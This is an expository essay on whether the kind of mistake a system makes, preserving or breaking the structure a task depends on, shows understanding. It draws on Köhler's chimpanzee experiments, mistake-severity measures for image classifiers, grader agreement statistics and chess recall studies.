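# Whether an AI's mistakes preserve task-relevant structure as a test of understanding

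## What does it mean to judge understanding by the kind of mistake?

Psychologists, teachers and computer scientists study wrong answers to learn how a person or a machine arrived at them. This error analysis can be used to test understanding. For example, pupils taking a school arithmetic test have to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:45 and the journey lasts 30 minutes. The right answer is 10:15. One pupil writes 11:15 and another writes 9:15. Both are wrong by exactly an hour and get no marks, but 11:15 is at least later than the departure time. The pupil who wrote 9:15 probably subtracted the 30 minutes instead of adding them, which puts the arrival before the departure.

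The proposal is that this difference is evidence of understanding. Somebody who grasps the question can still slip, for instance by carrying the hour twice, but their answer will tend to still make sense. Somebody who has only learned to add whenever a question contains two numbers has no way to keep the answer sensible when adding is wrong. If that is right, sorting many mistakes by what they preserve should distinguish competence from a good imitation of it, in a pupil, an ape or an AI model. A single mistake proves very little, since many times picked at random would also fall after 9:45.

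The structure of a right answer is the feature on which the task depends. A structure-preserving error is a wrong answer that keeps this feature, as 11:15 does, while a structure-breaking error loses it, however much the answer looks like the right one. A structure map is the stated rule for which feature counts in a given task. A different map can change the verdict. For example, a railway clerk who only wanted to know how many minutes past the hour the train gets in would find nothing wrong with either answer. Severity, meaning the harm an error does or its distance from the right answer, is a separate matter, and the two pupils' errors are equally severe.

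A test can be designed so that each wrong answer points to the rule that the test-taker missed. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) describes such a test for language models, which are AI models that learn to predict text. The model picks the sentence that completes a pattern, and each wrong candidate breaks a particular rule. In the puzzles on verbs like "load" (you can load hay onto a cart, or load a cart with hay), some wrong candidates break the rule that the doer of the action is the subject, and others have the wrong preposition.

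The alternative to understanding is surface pattern-matching, which means producing answers from superficial resemblance to past examples, without the relations that make answers right. It often relies on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training examples but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. Plausibility is one such feature. In ordinary prose, the reading that makes sense is nearly always the correct one, so a reader can usually find it without working out the grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested language models on sentences nested like the one in its title, some of them with odd meanings. In one case the grammar called for "orbited", but a model answered "cycled around", which made sense but didn't preserve the grammatical relation the question was about.

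### Why the score is not enough

Two systems can reach the same average accuracy in different ways, and *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that they may not even fail on the same items. Once both systems are right nearly all the time, their shared successes are poor evidence about whether they work alike. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) argues that the few errors are then the most informative trials.

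Researchers who study aphasia, the loss of language after a stroke or other brain injury, already use the kind of mistake as evidence, because the type of naming error a patient makes reflects which part of the language system is damaged. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) applied this method to a language model, disturbing its internal workings by increasing amounts while it named pictures. Under moderate disturbance, the model produced words with related meanings. With more disturbance it produced non-words, and eventually it failed to name the pictures at all. A count of correct names would have shown only the decline, so the kind of error gives information about a system's state that the score leaves out. The experiment does not settle whether that information is about understanding.

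Judging understanding by the kind of mistake requires a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on one occasion, with its limits and slips. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not follow the wording of the question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models that miscount the letters in "strawberry". The model receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the failure is more like a problem of perception than of reasoning.

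Researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to discount language models' successes, though with people they also use it to excuse failures. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) makes a fair objection to this. But people can excuse any failure as a slip if they don't have to say what caused it, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many cognitive scientists doubt that competence and performance can be separated so cleanly even in people. *Deflating Deflationism* sensibly requires the explanation of a failure to be better than the simple one, that the capacity is missing. The kind of mistake can help decide between these explanations, because a real limit on performance should produce a recognisable pattern of errors. For example, a model that has no access to individual letters should make mistakes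 about spelling but be no worse at saying what a strawberry is.

Some mistakes are hard to interpret. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) describes language models that failed mathematics questions in unfamiliar phrasing but did better when the questions were reworded, though the underlying task was the same. One could say that the phrasing hid a competence the models had, or that they were matching phrasings all along, since they needed familiar ones. The paper partly supports both readings, because it reports that many of the failures did not come from weak arithmetic and that surface cues steered the choice of method.

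### Systematic, structure-preserving, human-like

Three questions about a mistake are easy to confuse: whether it is systematic, whether it preserves task-relevant structure, and whether a person would have made it.

A systematic error recurs in a predictable form. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports a test in which people and language models gave the plurals of invented words. In English, both sometimes offered "sungi" for "sungus", on the pattern of "cactus" and "cacti". This error is systematic and human-like, meaning that people also make this kind of error on the same task. It also preserves the structure, if the map requires a plural to convey more than one. In Spanish, the older model ChatGPT-3.5 occasionally left the noun in the singular, which lost the structure. But systematic, human-like errors can lose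 the structure too. A pupil who subtracts whenever a question contains two numbers makes errors of this kind, and they lose the structure every time. Regular errors suggest that the pupil or model is following some rule, but the rule may be a bad one.

Claims that a model makes human-like mistakes need the same care. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared children aged four to nine, adults and image-recognition networks on distorted pictures. Children got the same noisy pictures wrong as adults far more often than chance would produce, while the networks got different ones wrong. This finding rests on error consistency, a measure based on which pictures two observers both get right or both get wrong. The measure ignores what they thought the picture showed, so calling a blurred cat a dog counts the same as calling it a teapot.

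A single model can make human-like errors of one kind but not another. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compared LLaVA, a model that takes in pictures as well as text, with aphasic patients on 175 naming items. The model's meaning-related errors tended to fall on the same items as the patients' did. Its errors involving similar-sounding words did not, which is consistent with LLaVA having no encoding of speech sounds. This difference from people has no obvious bearing on what the model understands about the things in the pictures.

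### Good errors and stupid ones

The idea that some mistakes reflect well on whoever makes them dates from a 1917 German text by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, which Köhler (1921) reprinted essentially unchanged in *Intelligenzprüfungen an Menschenaffen*. *The Mentality of Apes* (Köhler, 1925) describes his experiments on chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife, most of them from the first half of 1914. He put fruit where the chimpanzees could see it but not get at it directly, and left some indirect way open, often with boxes or sticks nearby. He wanted to know whether they solved such problems with insight. He paid as much attention to their failures as to their successes, and sorted their errors into three kinds.

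On 12 February 1914 the chimpanzee Chica could not reach fruit that hung close to a wall, even by jumping from the one box she had. She then picked up the box, held it as high as her head and pressed it against the wall. If it had stuck there, she could have climbed up and taken the fruit. This is one of Köhler's "good errors". It was good because she was really trying to get over the distance to the fruit, but it was an error because a box will not stay on a wall by itself.

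Other errors came from not grasping the conditions of the task at all. Grande, the most patient builder in the group, would stand on a box that rested on two others, notice that one of the supporting boxes was useful, and calmly pull it out. The fall startled her very much. Köhler saw this as late as 1916, after two years of building.

Köhler called the remaining kind crude stupidities arising from habit, and admitted that they almost made him angry. On 20 April 1914 Sultan, one of the ablest apes, wanted fruit that lay outside the bars, just out of reach of either of his two bamboo sticks. He dragged a box to the bars, though a box only helps when fruit hangs overhead, and soon pushed it away. Immediately afterwards he slid one stick out across the ground and pushed it along with the other until its tip touched the fruit. Neither attempt got him the fruit, but Köhler counts the second among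 the good errors because it connected the ape with the fruit for the first time.

Köhler lists eight habit errors and holds that such errors are after-effects of solutions that were once real. He says a chimpanzee that meets fruit outside the bars for the first time never drags a box over and climbs on it. His animals did so after weeks of using boxes to reach fruit overhead, typically when they were tired, ill or excited. He also liked to show visitors how an ape could reach hanging fruit by swinging a door open, and after about twenty performances the apes began turning to doors where other methods were easier. Repetition had led the apes to use a solution even where it didn't suit the situation.

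This gave him an argument against the theory that apes assemble solutions from random movements by keeping whatever works. If that theory were right, meaningless fragments should come first and solutions later, and he saw the reverse. But the argument depends on his having watched the apes' first solutions. An animal drilled in a trick it never understood could misapply it in exactly the same way, so an observer who saw only the error could not tell whether the animal had ever understood the trick. The same doubt applies to AI models that repeat a familiar solution where it does not fit.

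Later in the book, Köhler uses the good errors to answer the suggestion that the apes were copying people. He replies that no human being would ever have shown them how to hold a box up against a wall. So these errors counted in the apes' favour partly because they were unlike anything a person would do. He was also wary of successes that looked human. An ape on a ladder greatly impressed visitors, but his apes used ladders much as they used planks and poles, and he concluded that outward resemblance to human procedure "is no criterion".

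The weak point of this test is how errors are sorted. Köhler had no structure map fixed in advance, and he counted an error as "good" partly because it made a favourable impression on an observer who could forget about human standards. Chica's error with the box shows that the sorting also depends on which map is chosen. She kept the relation that a higher platform brings the fruit nearer, but lost the relation that a platform has to rest on something. If the map is about support rather than height, her error belongs in the same category as Grande's missing pier.

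### Relations and new cases

Köhler used "insight" to mean a grasp of how things relate to each other through their own properties, rather than just having often encountered them together. The proposal needs a similar kind of understanding: a grasp of the relations that make answers right. We can test for it because someone who grasps a relation should be able to use it in a new case.

One of his experiments did this with a shallow tray that had one side missing. The tray lay outside the bars with fruit in it and its open side facing away from the ape, so she had to push the fruit away from herself with a stick before she could bring it round. At first Grande kept pulling the fruit straight towards her. When Köhler turned the tray so that the opening lay to the side, she solved the problem at once. He turned it back by stages, and she solved the harder positions too. When he turned it the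 other way, she took the fruit round by the right. Each position needed different movements, so she could not have been replaying a fixed sequence.

Later work gives reason for caution about apes' understanding. Horner and Whiten (2007) tested six chimpanzees on a tube with a trap that food falls into if moved the wrong way. Two developed a successful strategy but showed no evidence of representing how the trap worked. Three- and four-year-old children were similarly limited, and tended to copy a demonstrator's actions whether or not those actions mattered.

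Some philosophers hold that behaviour, including mistakes, can never settle whether a system understands, because two systems might behave alike in every case and still differ internally. Researchers can still ask whether a system whose mistakes preserve task-relevant structure does better on new problems, without resolving that dispute.

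## How can one measure whether a mistake keeps the structure?

Köhler sorted his apes' errors by eye, after he had watched them happen. Other people can repeat such a sorting only if they have a rule that gives the same result whoever applies it. Such a rule can be stated using the structure map, a function s that takes any possible answer and returns the feature that matters to the task. If the right answer is y, a wrong answer r is a structure-preserving error when s(r) = s(y) and a structure-breaking error otherwise.

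In the train question, s returns "after departure" for both 10:15 and 11:15, and "before departure" for 9:15. A useful map discards some of the detail and keeps the part the task depends on. The test only repeats the score if s returns the whole answer unchanged, because every error then breaks the structure. It is also useless if s returns the same thing for every answer, because no error can then break the structure.

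An answer can also keep part of the structure. The graded version of the test uses a distance between s(r) and s(y), which is zero when r loses nothing that matters. For example, if a pupil has to date five historical events and the map s keeps only their order, the distance could be the number of pairs of events, out of ten, that the pupil puts in the wrong order. A pupil who dates every event fifty years too late gets no date right but has a distance of 0. A pupil who reverses the whole sequence has a distance of 10, even if the middle date is right.

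### Choosing the map first

Researchers have to choose the map before they see the errors, because nearly every wrong answer shares something with the right one. Even 9:15 has the right number of minutes past the hour. A researcher who hoped to find understanding could pick out that feature afterwards and count the error as one that keeps the structure.

The temptation to choose a map of which answers are close to each other after seeing the errors is greatest where reasonable people would choose different maps. Researchers dispute whether a chess position keeps its structure when the pieces are shifted across the board, and a wrong number can match the right one in most of its digits but be far from it in value. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, give the example of a model that fails to recognise a house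 cat. In a project about DNA, "jaguar" may be a better mistake than "dog", because jaguars and house cats are closer relatives. If the model is watching a trail camera for animal control, "dog" is probably better. Neither map is wrong, so the choice has to depend on the purpose of the task, and it can be made before anyone looks at the errors.

### The chance rate

The share of a model's wrong answers that preserve the structure should be compared with the chance rate, which is the share that would preserve it if the model picked its wrong answers at random. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 wrong answers preserve the structure. On a multiple-choice test where one of the four wrong options to each question preserves it, the chance rate is 25%, so the model did much better than chance. If three of the four wrong options preserve it, the chance rate is 75%, and the model did worse than chance.

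A simple correction is to subtract the chance rate from the observed share and divide by the most that the share could have exceeded it:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The result is 1 if every error preserves the structure and 0 if errors preserve it only as often as they would by chance. The model in the example gets 0.47 on the first test and −0.60 on the second.

Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, use the graded form of this correction. They tested 18 vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, on questions about animals and plants. In one of their worked examples, a bird's wing is blue and the wrong options are purple, green and yellow. The options' perceived similarity to blue is 0.498 for purple, 0.134 for green and 0.053 for yellow, so a random pick among them averages 0.228. After the correction, purple scores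 0.35, green −0.12 and yellow −0.23. Green is a little similar to blue, but it scores below zero because it is less similar than a random pick among the wrong options would be on average.

Open questions have no list of wrong options, so the chance rate depends on whether we let the blind guesser know which answers are common. The results from the biology test suggest that we should. In one part of the test, half of the pictures showed chordates, the group that includes all animals with backbones, so answering "Chordata" every time was right on 50% of them. Three of the 18 models did worse. Another task was to measure beetles against a scale bar. Giving the same length and width every time came within 20% of the truth on 41% of items, and 15 models failed to beat that. Most of their answers were in the right units but varied far too little, and Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models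 were recalling a size instead of measuring one. Many of these wrong answers would look sensible if read one at a time.

### How much one mistake should move a judgement

Suppose that competent systems preserve the structure in 80% of their errors, and surface pattern-matchers in 40% (both figures are invented). By Bayes' rule, each structure-preserving error then doubles the odds that the system is competent rather than a pattern-matcher. Each structure-breaking error cuts those odds to a third, because competent systems break the structure in 20% of their errors and pattern-matchers in 60%.

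Someone who starts with even odds would therefore move to 2 to 1 in favour of competence after one preserving error, or to 3 to 1 against it after one breaking error. A single error is weak evidence, but the factors multiply. Eight preserving errors and two breaking ones bring the odds to 256/9, or about 28 to 1 in favour. Four preserving errors and six breaking ones bring them to about 46 to 1 against.

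This method depends on the two rates being far apart. If pattern-matchers preserved the structure in 75% of their errors, the same eight preserving errors and two breaking ones would move the odds only from 1 to about 1.07. We can't use the chance rate as an estimate of the pattern-matchers' rate, because a system that picks similar-looking answers may preserve the structure much more often than one that guesses at random. Researchers have to measure the pattern-matchers' rate on systems known to lack the competence in question. This is the hardest part of the method to carry out, because it requires another way of telling which systems are competent.

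Multiplying the factors also assumes that the errors are independent once we know what kind of system made them, and often they aren't. A pupil who carries the hour twice may do so on all ten questions about trains. Ten such errors, treated as independent, would multiply the odds of competence by 1,024, but because they have a single cause, the right factor is closer to 2. The same thing happens in tests of AI models. Rayeed and colleagues compared their 18 models with BioCLIP-2, a specialist model that makes one guess at the species in each picture. They derived the genus, family, order and so on from that guess, so one bad guess can produce several wrong answers.

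Survey statisticians roughly correct for clustered observations by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 errors in clusters of ten are equivalent to about 18 independent errors. When the causes of the errors are known, it is simpler to count each cause once.

### Measuring mistakes with a tree of categories

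Image recognition is a useful example because researchers have tried several measures on the same data and found their flaws. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) arranges the possible labels in a tree of categories and defines the severity of a mistake as the height of the lowest category that contains both the guess and the truth. Suppose "spaniel" and "poodle" join at "dog", one level up, and "dog" and "cat" join at "mammal", one level above that. Calling a spaniel a poodle then has a severity of 1, and calling it a cat has a severity of 2.

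Each level of the tree works as a structure map. If the map returns the kind of animal, "poodle" preserves the structure and "cat" breaks it. If the map returns "mammal" or "not a mammal", both preserve it. An error's severity is the most specific level at which it preserves the structure. This measure works only if the task depends on the categories in the tree.

Bertinetto and colleagues found that the number of mistakes made by well-known image-recognition networks had fallen sharply over the years, but that the severity of the mistakes had hardly changed. They tried to reduce the severity with training methods that penalised distant mistakes more heavily. They measured success partly by averaging severity over only the images a network got wrong.

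Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) showed in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that this average can improve when a system makes more mistakes. For example, a system that makes 100 errors with a total severity of 600 has an average of 6. If it made the same 100 errors and another 100 with a severity of 1 each, the total would be 700 over 200 errors, and the average would fall to 3.5. The system would be strictly worse, but its mistakes would appear much milder. The average falls whenever the extra errors are milder than the existing average. When Karthik and colleagues counted the errors at each level of severity, they found that the new training methods had lowered the average largely by adding many mild errors, while the severe ones remained.

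Their remedy was to average over all the images, counting each right answer as zero severity. If the example has 1,000 images, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and the second system correctly comes out worse. Published results show how far the two averages can disagree. The first two rows below come from Bertinetto and colleagues. The other two come from *Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025), which compared its own method with earlier ones on photographs of living things. The two pairs use different trees, so severities can't be compared between them.

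| Training method | Wrong answers | Average severity, errors only | Average severity, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Heavier penalty for distant mistakes | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Hier-COS | 28.9% | 2.06 | 0.59 |
| Earlier method (Barz and Denzler) | 62.6% | 1.99 | 1.24 |

In the last row, a network that gets most images wrong has the mildest errors of its pair.

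The share of errors that preserve the structure can mislead in the same way. If 40 of a system's 100 errors preserve the structure, the share is 40%. If the system makes 100 more errors that preserve it, the share rises to 70%, and on the invented rates above the system would start to look competent.

Averaging over all questions has a drawback too, because the result again depends heavily on the overall score. Bertinetto and colleagues found that this average rose and fell almost in step with the plain error rate, and the organisers of the ImageNet image-recognition competition had already dropped a similar measure because it ranked the entries in the same order as the error rate did. For a test of understanding, it seems better to report the two kinds of error separately, each as a share of all questions. In the last example, the system goes from 60 breaking and 40 preserving errors per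 1,000 questions to 60 breaking and 140 preserving. These figures show that the system has got worse overall and that its breaking errors are as common as before.

Severity can also fall without any change in what a system knows. Karthik and colleagues took an ordinary trained network and changed only the rule for choosing its answer, from the most probable label to the one with the lowest expected severity. If a network puts 40% on "rose", 30% on "bus" and 30% on "car", the most probable label is "rose", but "bus" is safer because it would be only a mild mistake if the picture showed a car. The new rule never changes the answer when one label has more than half the probability, so most of the benefit was in the network's second and later guesses. The method still beat its rivals at ranking guesses when the researchers shuffled the labels at random around the tree. So a system given a tree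 can make its guesses fit it, even if the tree is meaningless. Testers who want evidence of understanding should therefore keep the tree out of the system's training and out of the rule that picks its answers.

### What researchers use now

The measures from 2019 and 2021 are still in use, usually together. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) reported the error rate and both averages. Sani and Anand object that which model comes out best often depends on the measure, and that both averages depend on the shape of the tree. For instance, a label with no close relatives in the tree can only produce severe errors. They propose a score that compares a model's whole ranking of the labels with the ranking that the tree implies. But when only the first guess counts, this score is the same as accuracy, so it can't distinguish between kinds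 of mistake in a single answer.

Researchers haven't settled on a single measure. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports several, including the number of steps along the tree from the guess to the right answer and whether the two share a category at one fixed level. The latter is the yes-or-no test of s(r) = s(y). *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) uses a standard classification of drugs to score severity, giving 0 to the right drug and higher values to drugs from more distant classes. Lanus and colleagues let the tester set the weight of each branch, so the tree can reflect both biology and the consequences of a mistake.

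Rayeed and colleagues still average severity over wrong answers only, because they want to measure how bad a model's mistakes are, but they report the share of right answers next to it. For a picture of a green treefrog, a different treefrog of the same genus has a severity of 1, a toad 3 and a mouse 5. They also use a similarity score that gives less credit for sharing a very common category. The mouse scores only 0.05 because the category it shares with the frog, chordates, covers half the pictures, so the score partly corrects for matches that would occur by chance.

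A mistake that lands close to the right answer on a taxonomic tree does not show that the model has grasped the tree. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) reports that vision-language models often name the most specific category correctly but get a broader one wrong, as if someone recognised a treefrog but denied that it was an amphibian. Such a model may mistake one treefrog for another simply because they look alike.

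### Do graders agree?

A computer can look up two labels in a tree, but a judge has to decide whether a translation keeps the meaning of a sentence, and judges differ. Researchers often measure the judges' agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance in the same way as the formula above. Kappa is 1 when the judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

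Rayeed and colleagues asked three people to rate 306 of the models' answers and compared the ratings with their automatic score. Kappa between the score and the raters was 0.72, about 91% of the raters' agreement with each other. But the 306 answers included right ones, which are easy to agree on, so this figure may overstate how well the score judges mistakes. When the researchers compared wrong answers that the raters gave credit with wrong answers that they rejected, the score ranked the credited answer higher in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

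The automatic score and the human raters disagreed most over left and right. Three times a model answered "right wing" when the marked part was the left wing. Each answer scored more than half marks automatically, because the two wings are close together on the layout of a bird's body used for scoring, but the raters gave it zero. The raters were surely correct, since the options listed the two wings separately and the side was part of the question. The researchers were right to fix the layout in advance, but it didn't suit these questions, and they needed human raters to discover that.

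Kappa can mislead when one class is much more common than the other. If two raters each call half of 100 errors structure-preserving and agree on 92 of them, kappa is 0.84. If they each call 95 of the errors structure-preserving and again agree on 92, kappa is only 0.16, because they would agree on about 90 by chance. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026) met this problem when checking a set of plant images where over 90% of the labels were correct, and used Gwet's AC1 instead, which stays high in such cases and would be 0.91 in the second example. For sorting errors, I think kappa's low figure is more informative.

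 The two raters each called five errors structure-breaking, and they agreed on only one of them.

Agreement also tends to fall as the classes become finer. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026), two people checked test questions for AI systems that look up documents before they answer. Their kappa was 0.47 for how correct the answers were. When they assigned 60 of the questions to fine categories, they agreed on 28.6%, against 12.5% expected by chance. The categories were for questions, not errors, but a scheme with many kinds of error would probably have the same problem. Raters have less to disagree about when they use a yes-or-no map with a written rule.

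Using AI models as graders is cheaper, but there seem to be no good figures for how well two of them agree on whether the same errors preserve the structure. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes close. It sorts models' mistakes about pictures into classes such as "object blindness" and "semantic drift", once with a fixed rule and once with GPT-4o. It reports a kappa, but this compares how often two models' failures fall into each class, on different images, and the paper warns that it is not an estimate of reliability.

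Neither grader could see the pictures. The fixed rule also relies heavily on whether the answer shares any words with the reference answer, so a model that answered "couch" when the reference was "sofa" could be marked as failing to recognize the object. Such a rule measures surface resemblance, which the structure map is supposed to ignore. Two AI graders could also agree because they learned the same bias from similar training data, so their agreement would need to be checked against human ratings, using only wrong answers.

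## Do chess masters make different mistakes, or only fewer?

Chess suits this kind of test because ratings based on tournament results measure players' skill without anyone having to classify their mistakes. On the American scale, class A players are rated 1800 to 1999, experts 2000 to 2199 and masters 2200 or more.

The best-known experiment on chess skill dates back to a 1946 study by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. In its usual form, a player looks at a position from a real game for about five seconds and then rebuilds it from memory on an empty board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, gave this task to 25 players, with positions averaging 25 pieces. Masters put about 19 pieces back on the right squares, and class A players about 9. When the pieces were scattered at random, masters got about 4 right and class A players about 3. Masters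 evidently remember something about how pieces are arranged in real games, rather than having much better memories in general. Their mistakes might show what they remember.

### What holds a chunk together

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a class A player and a beginner. They treated pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other as a chunk, a group that the player stores as one unit. A typical chunk is a castled king with the pawns in front of it. On middle-game positions, the master recalled an average of 7.7 chunks of 2.5 pieces each, and the beginner recalled 5.3 chunks of 1.9 pieces each. Lane and Gobet (2011), in *Perception in Chess and Beyond*, suggest that the master's chunks were this small because a hand can hold only a few pieces, since masters who rebuilt positions on a computer produced chunks of up to 15 pieces.

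Chase and Simon also examined pairs of pieces that a player placed in succession. They noted whether one piece attacked or defended the other, whether the two were on neighbouring squares, and whether they were the same colour or type, then counted how often each combination of these relations occurred. In the memory task, the master's counts had a correlation of 0.95 with the beginner's, higher than the 0.91 with the class A player's. If masters remembered attacks and defences while beginners remembered only shapes, the master's counts should have differed from the beginner's.

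The counts include correct placements as well as errors, so they aren't a direct test of mistakes. They still pose a problem for the proposal, because attack and defence are the obvious choice of structure in chess. Linhares and Freitas (2010), in a critique of the 1973 study, argued that the result invalidated its whole analysis of chunks. Lane and Gobet replied that players of all levels build chunks from the same perceptual elements, and that skill shows in the speed and size of the chunks.

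Counting relations between pairs of pieces may also miss how pieces cooperate, because a queen and a rook can both threaten the enemy king without attacking or defending each other. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks in the positions they had used. In 11 of them, the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk. But they checked only the master's chunks, so we don't know how often the beginner grouped attacking pieces this way.

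Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, repeated the experiment with 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. They defined a chunk as a group of pieces that a participant recalled together on two successive attempts at the same position. When they counted every kind of relation between successive pieces, the two groups were nearly the same, with 2.81 for players and 2.66 for non-players. When they counted only attack and defence, players had about twice as many, 0.47 against 0.23.

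About 63% of the players' chunks contained an attack or a defence, compared with 36% of the non-players'. Non-players don't understand attacks, so their 36% probably comes from remembering neighbouring pieces, which often defend each other. This makes it a better baseline than random placement. On these figures, finding an attack or defence in one chunk multiplies the odds that the person plays chess by only about 1.7.

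Among the rated players, the number of attack and defence relations correlated only 0.20 with rating, while the size of a player's largest chunk correlated 0.60. With 25 players, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so Gong and colleagues could easily have missed a modest link between relations and rating. Their strongest player was rated 2166, so the sample included no masters. The study gives good evidence that people who know the rules remember different things from people who don't, but no evidence that strong players remember different relations from weak ones.

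### Missing pieces and misplaced pieces

Gobet and Simon counted the pieces a player left out separately from those put on a wrong square. The table gives the averages for ordinary game positions. Its last column is calculated from their figures and the average of 25 pieces per position.

| Players | Pieces left out | Pieces misplaced | Misplaced, as a share of pieces placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2.0 | 3.9 | 17% |
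| Experts | 4.3 | 7.8 | 38% |
| Class A | 12.5 | 3.2 | 26% |

Masters made far fewer errors in total than class A players because they left out far fewer pieces, but they put about as many on wrong squares. Experts, who rank between the two, misplaced the most pieces. So the mix of errors changes with skill, though part of the change may come from how willing players are to guess, since someone who places fewer pieces has fewer chances to misplace one.

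These counts don't show whether the misplaced pieces kept the structure. Chase and Simon noticed that players usually began with what they remembered well, then slowed down, adding pieces one by one and making more errors. In this later phase, they often seemed to be working out where a piece ought to be, based on where it would function well or where it often stands in real games. The master did this more than the other two players.

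Such errors seem to preserve structure, but whether they do depends on which of Chase and Simon's two reasons led the player to choose the square. A player who puts a rook where it would support an attack is using the relations in this position, while one who puts it on its usual square may be ignoring the position altogether. De Groot calculated that a player could get more than 44% of the pieces right by setting up an average position from master games, which is better than Gobet and Simon's class A players did after looking at the board. To credit a master with understanding, a tester therefore has to show that the misplaced pieces fit this position better than pieces placed according to the average position would.

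Linhares, Freitas and colleagues (2012) come closest to such a test in *Entanglement of perception and reasoning in the combinatorial game of chess*. They had grandmasters, masters and beginners view and rebuild each position twice, sorted the errors into 25 types, and compared poor reconstructions with intermediate and "strategically perfect" ones. According to Gong and colleagues' summary, the types of error, particularly missed attacks, separated strong players from weak ones. This supports the idea that masters make different mistakes, because their reconstructions tend to keep the attacks.

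A count of missed attacks has to allow for missing pieces, though. Suppose a position has 24 pieces and a beginner places 12 of them correctly, without favouring pieces that attack each other. Both the attacker and its target will be on the board only about 24% of the time, so the beginner loses about 76% of the attacks. A master who likewise places 22 of the 24 loses about 16%. This difference comes entirely from the number of pieces each player remembered. Missed attacks are evidence of a different kind of memory only to the extent that beginners lose more of them than their missing pieces would explain.

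Bilalic (2010) cites McGregor and Howes (2002), *The role of attack and defence semantics in skilled players' memory*, for the view that experts' stored patterns include relations between pieces as well as the squares where pieces usually stand.

Lane and Chang provide further evidence that chess memory is partly conceptual in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*. They tested 79 players on their memory for positions and their knowledge of chess. The two scores had a correlation of 0.67, and knowledge still explained 16% of the differences in memory after the researchers allowed for how much the players had played and studied. Lane and Chang conclude that players use both concepts and familiar patterns.

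The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* gives the "bad bishop" as a possible example of such a concept. This is a bishop stuck behind pawns that stand on squares of its own colour. Two boards can both contain a bad bishop and have almost nothing else in common. A player who remembered the concept but forgot the details might put the bishop one diagonal step from where it stood, where it would still be on the right colour and could still be stuck. Under the usual scoring, this error counts the same as putting the bishop on the other side of the board, free to move.

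### Is a shifted position the same position?

People disagree about what counts as the structure of a chess position, which makes it harder to say which errors preserve it. Linhares and Freitas asked readers to imagine a position with every piece moved the same distance across the board. They reported that experts had told them this "means nothing, it's the very same position". If the experts are right, a player who rebuilt a position one column too far to the right would misplace every piece but still preserve all the structure that mattered.

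Lane and Gobet, one of whom is an international master, write in their reply that any master would cringe at the claim. They took the position Linhares and Freitas had used, which is a win for White, and moved the pieces down and to the left. In the new position Black isn't in check but has no legal move, so the game is a draw.

Their other example is a famous checkmate that depends on the corner of the board. Chess players letter the columns a to h from White's left and number the rows 1 to 8 from White's side. Black has a king on b8, a rook on c8 and pawns on a7 and b7. White has a knight on c7 and a queen on f4, and it is White's turn. The knight blocks the diagonal between the queen and the black king.

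1. The knight moves from c7 to a6. It now attacks the king on b8, and so does the queen, because the diagonal is open. With two pieces giving check at once, the king has to move, and its only safe square is a8.
2. The queen moves to b8, right next to the king. The king can't take it because the knight protects it, so the rook has to take it.
3. The knight returns to c7 and gives check. The king on a8 has the edge of the board on two sides, and its own rook and pawns occupy b8, a7 and b7. It has nowhere to go, and nothing can take the knight, so this is checkmate.

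If all six pieces start one column further to the right, with the black king on c8, White can try the same manoeuvre. The knight goes to b6 and the king to b8. The queen goes to c8 and the rook takes it. But when the knight gives its final check from d7, the king can step to a7 or a8, squares that had no counterpart in the original position, and White has given away the queen for nothing. The attacks and defences among the six pieces were the same at the start, and the pieces made the same moves, but their distance from the edge of the board had changed.

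Gobet and Simon give an example with only two pieces. A white pawn on d2 defends a bishop on e3, and the bishop controls nine squares if the board is otherwise empty. If the pawn is on g6 and the bishop on h7, the pawn still defends the bishop, but the bishop controls only one square.

Lane and Gobet accept that most shifts of the first position would leave the verdict unchanged, and that a player who learns that a pawn on d4 can take a knight on e5 could apply this to a pawn on e4 and a knight on f5. So the dispute is partly about scale. Relations between pieces are a good map for a single capture, but a map of a whole position also has to include the edges of the board and, ideally, the result with best play. A reconstruction that moves the corner checkmate one column to the right keeps the relations between the pieces but changes the result, so whether it preserves the structure depends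 on which map is used.

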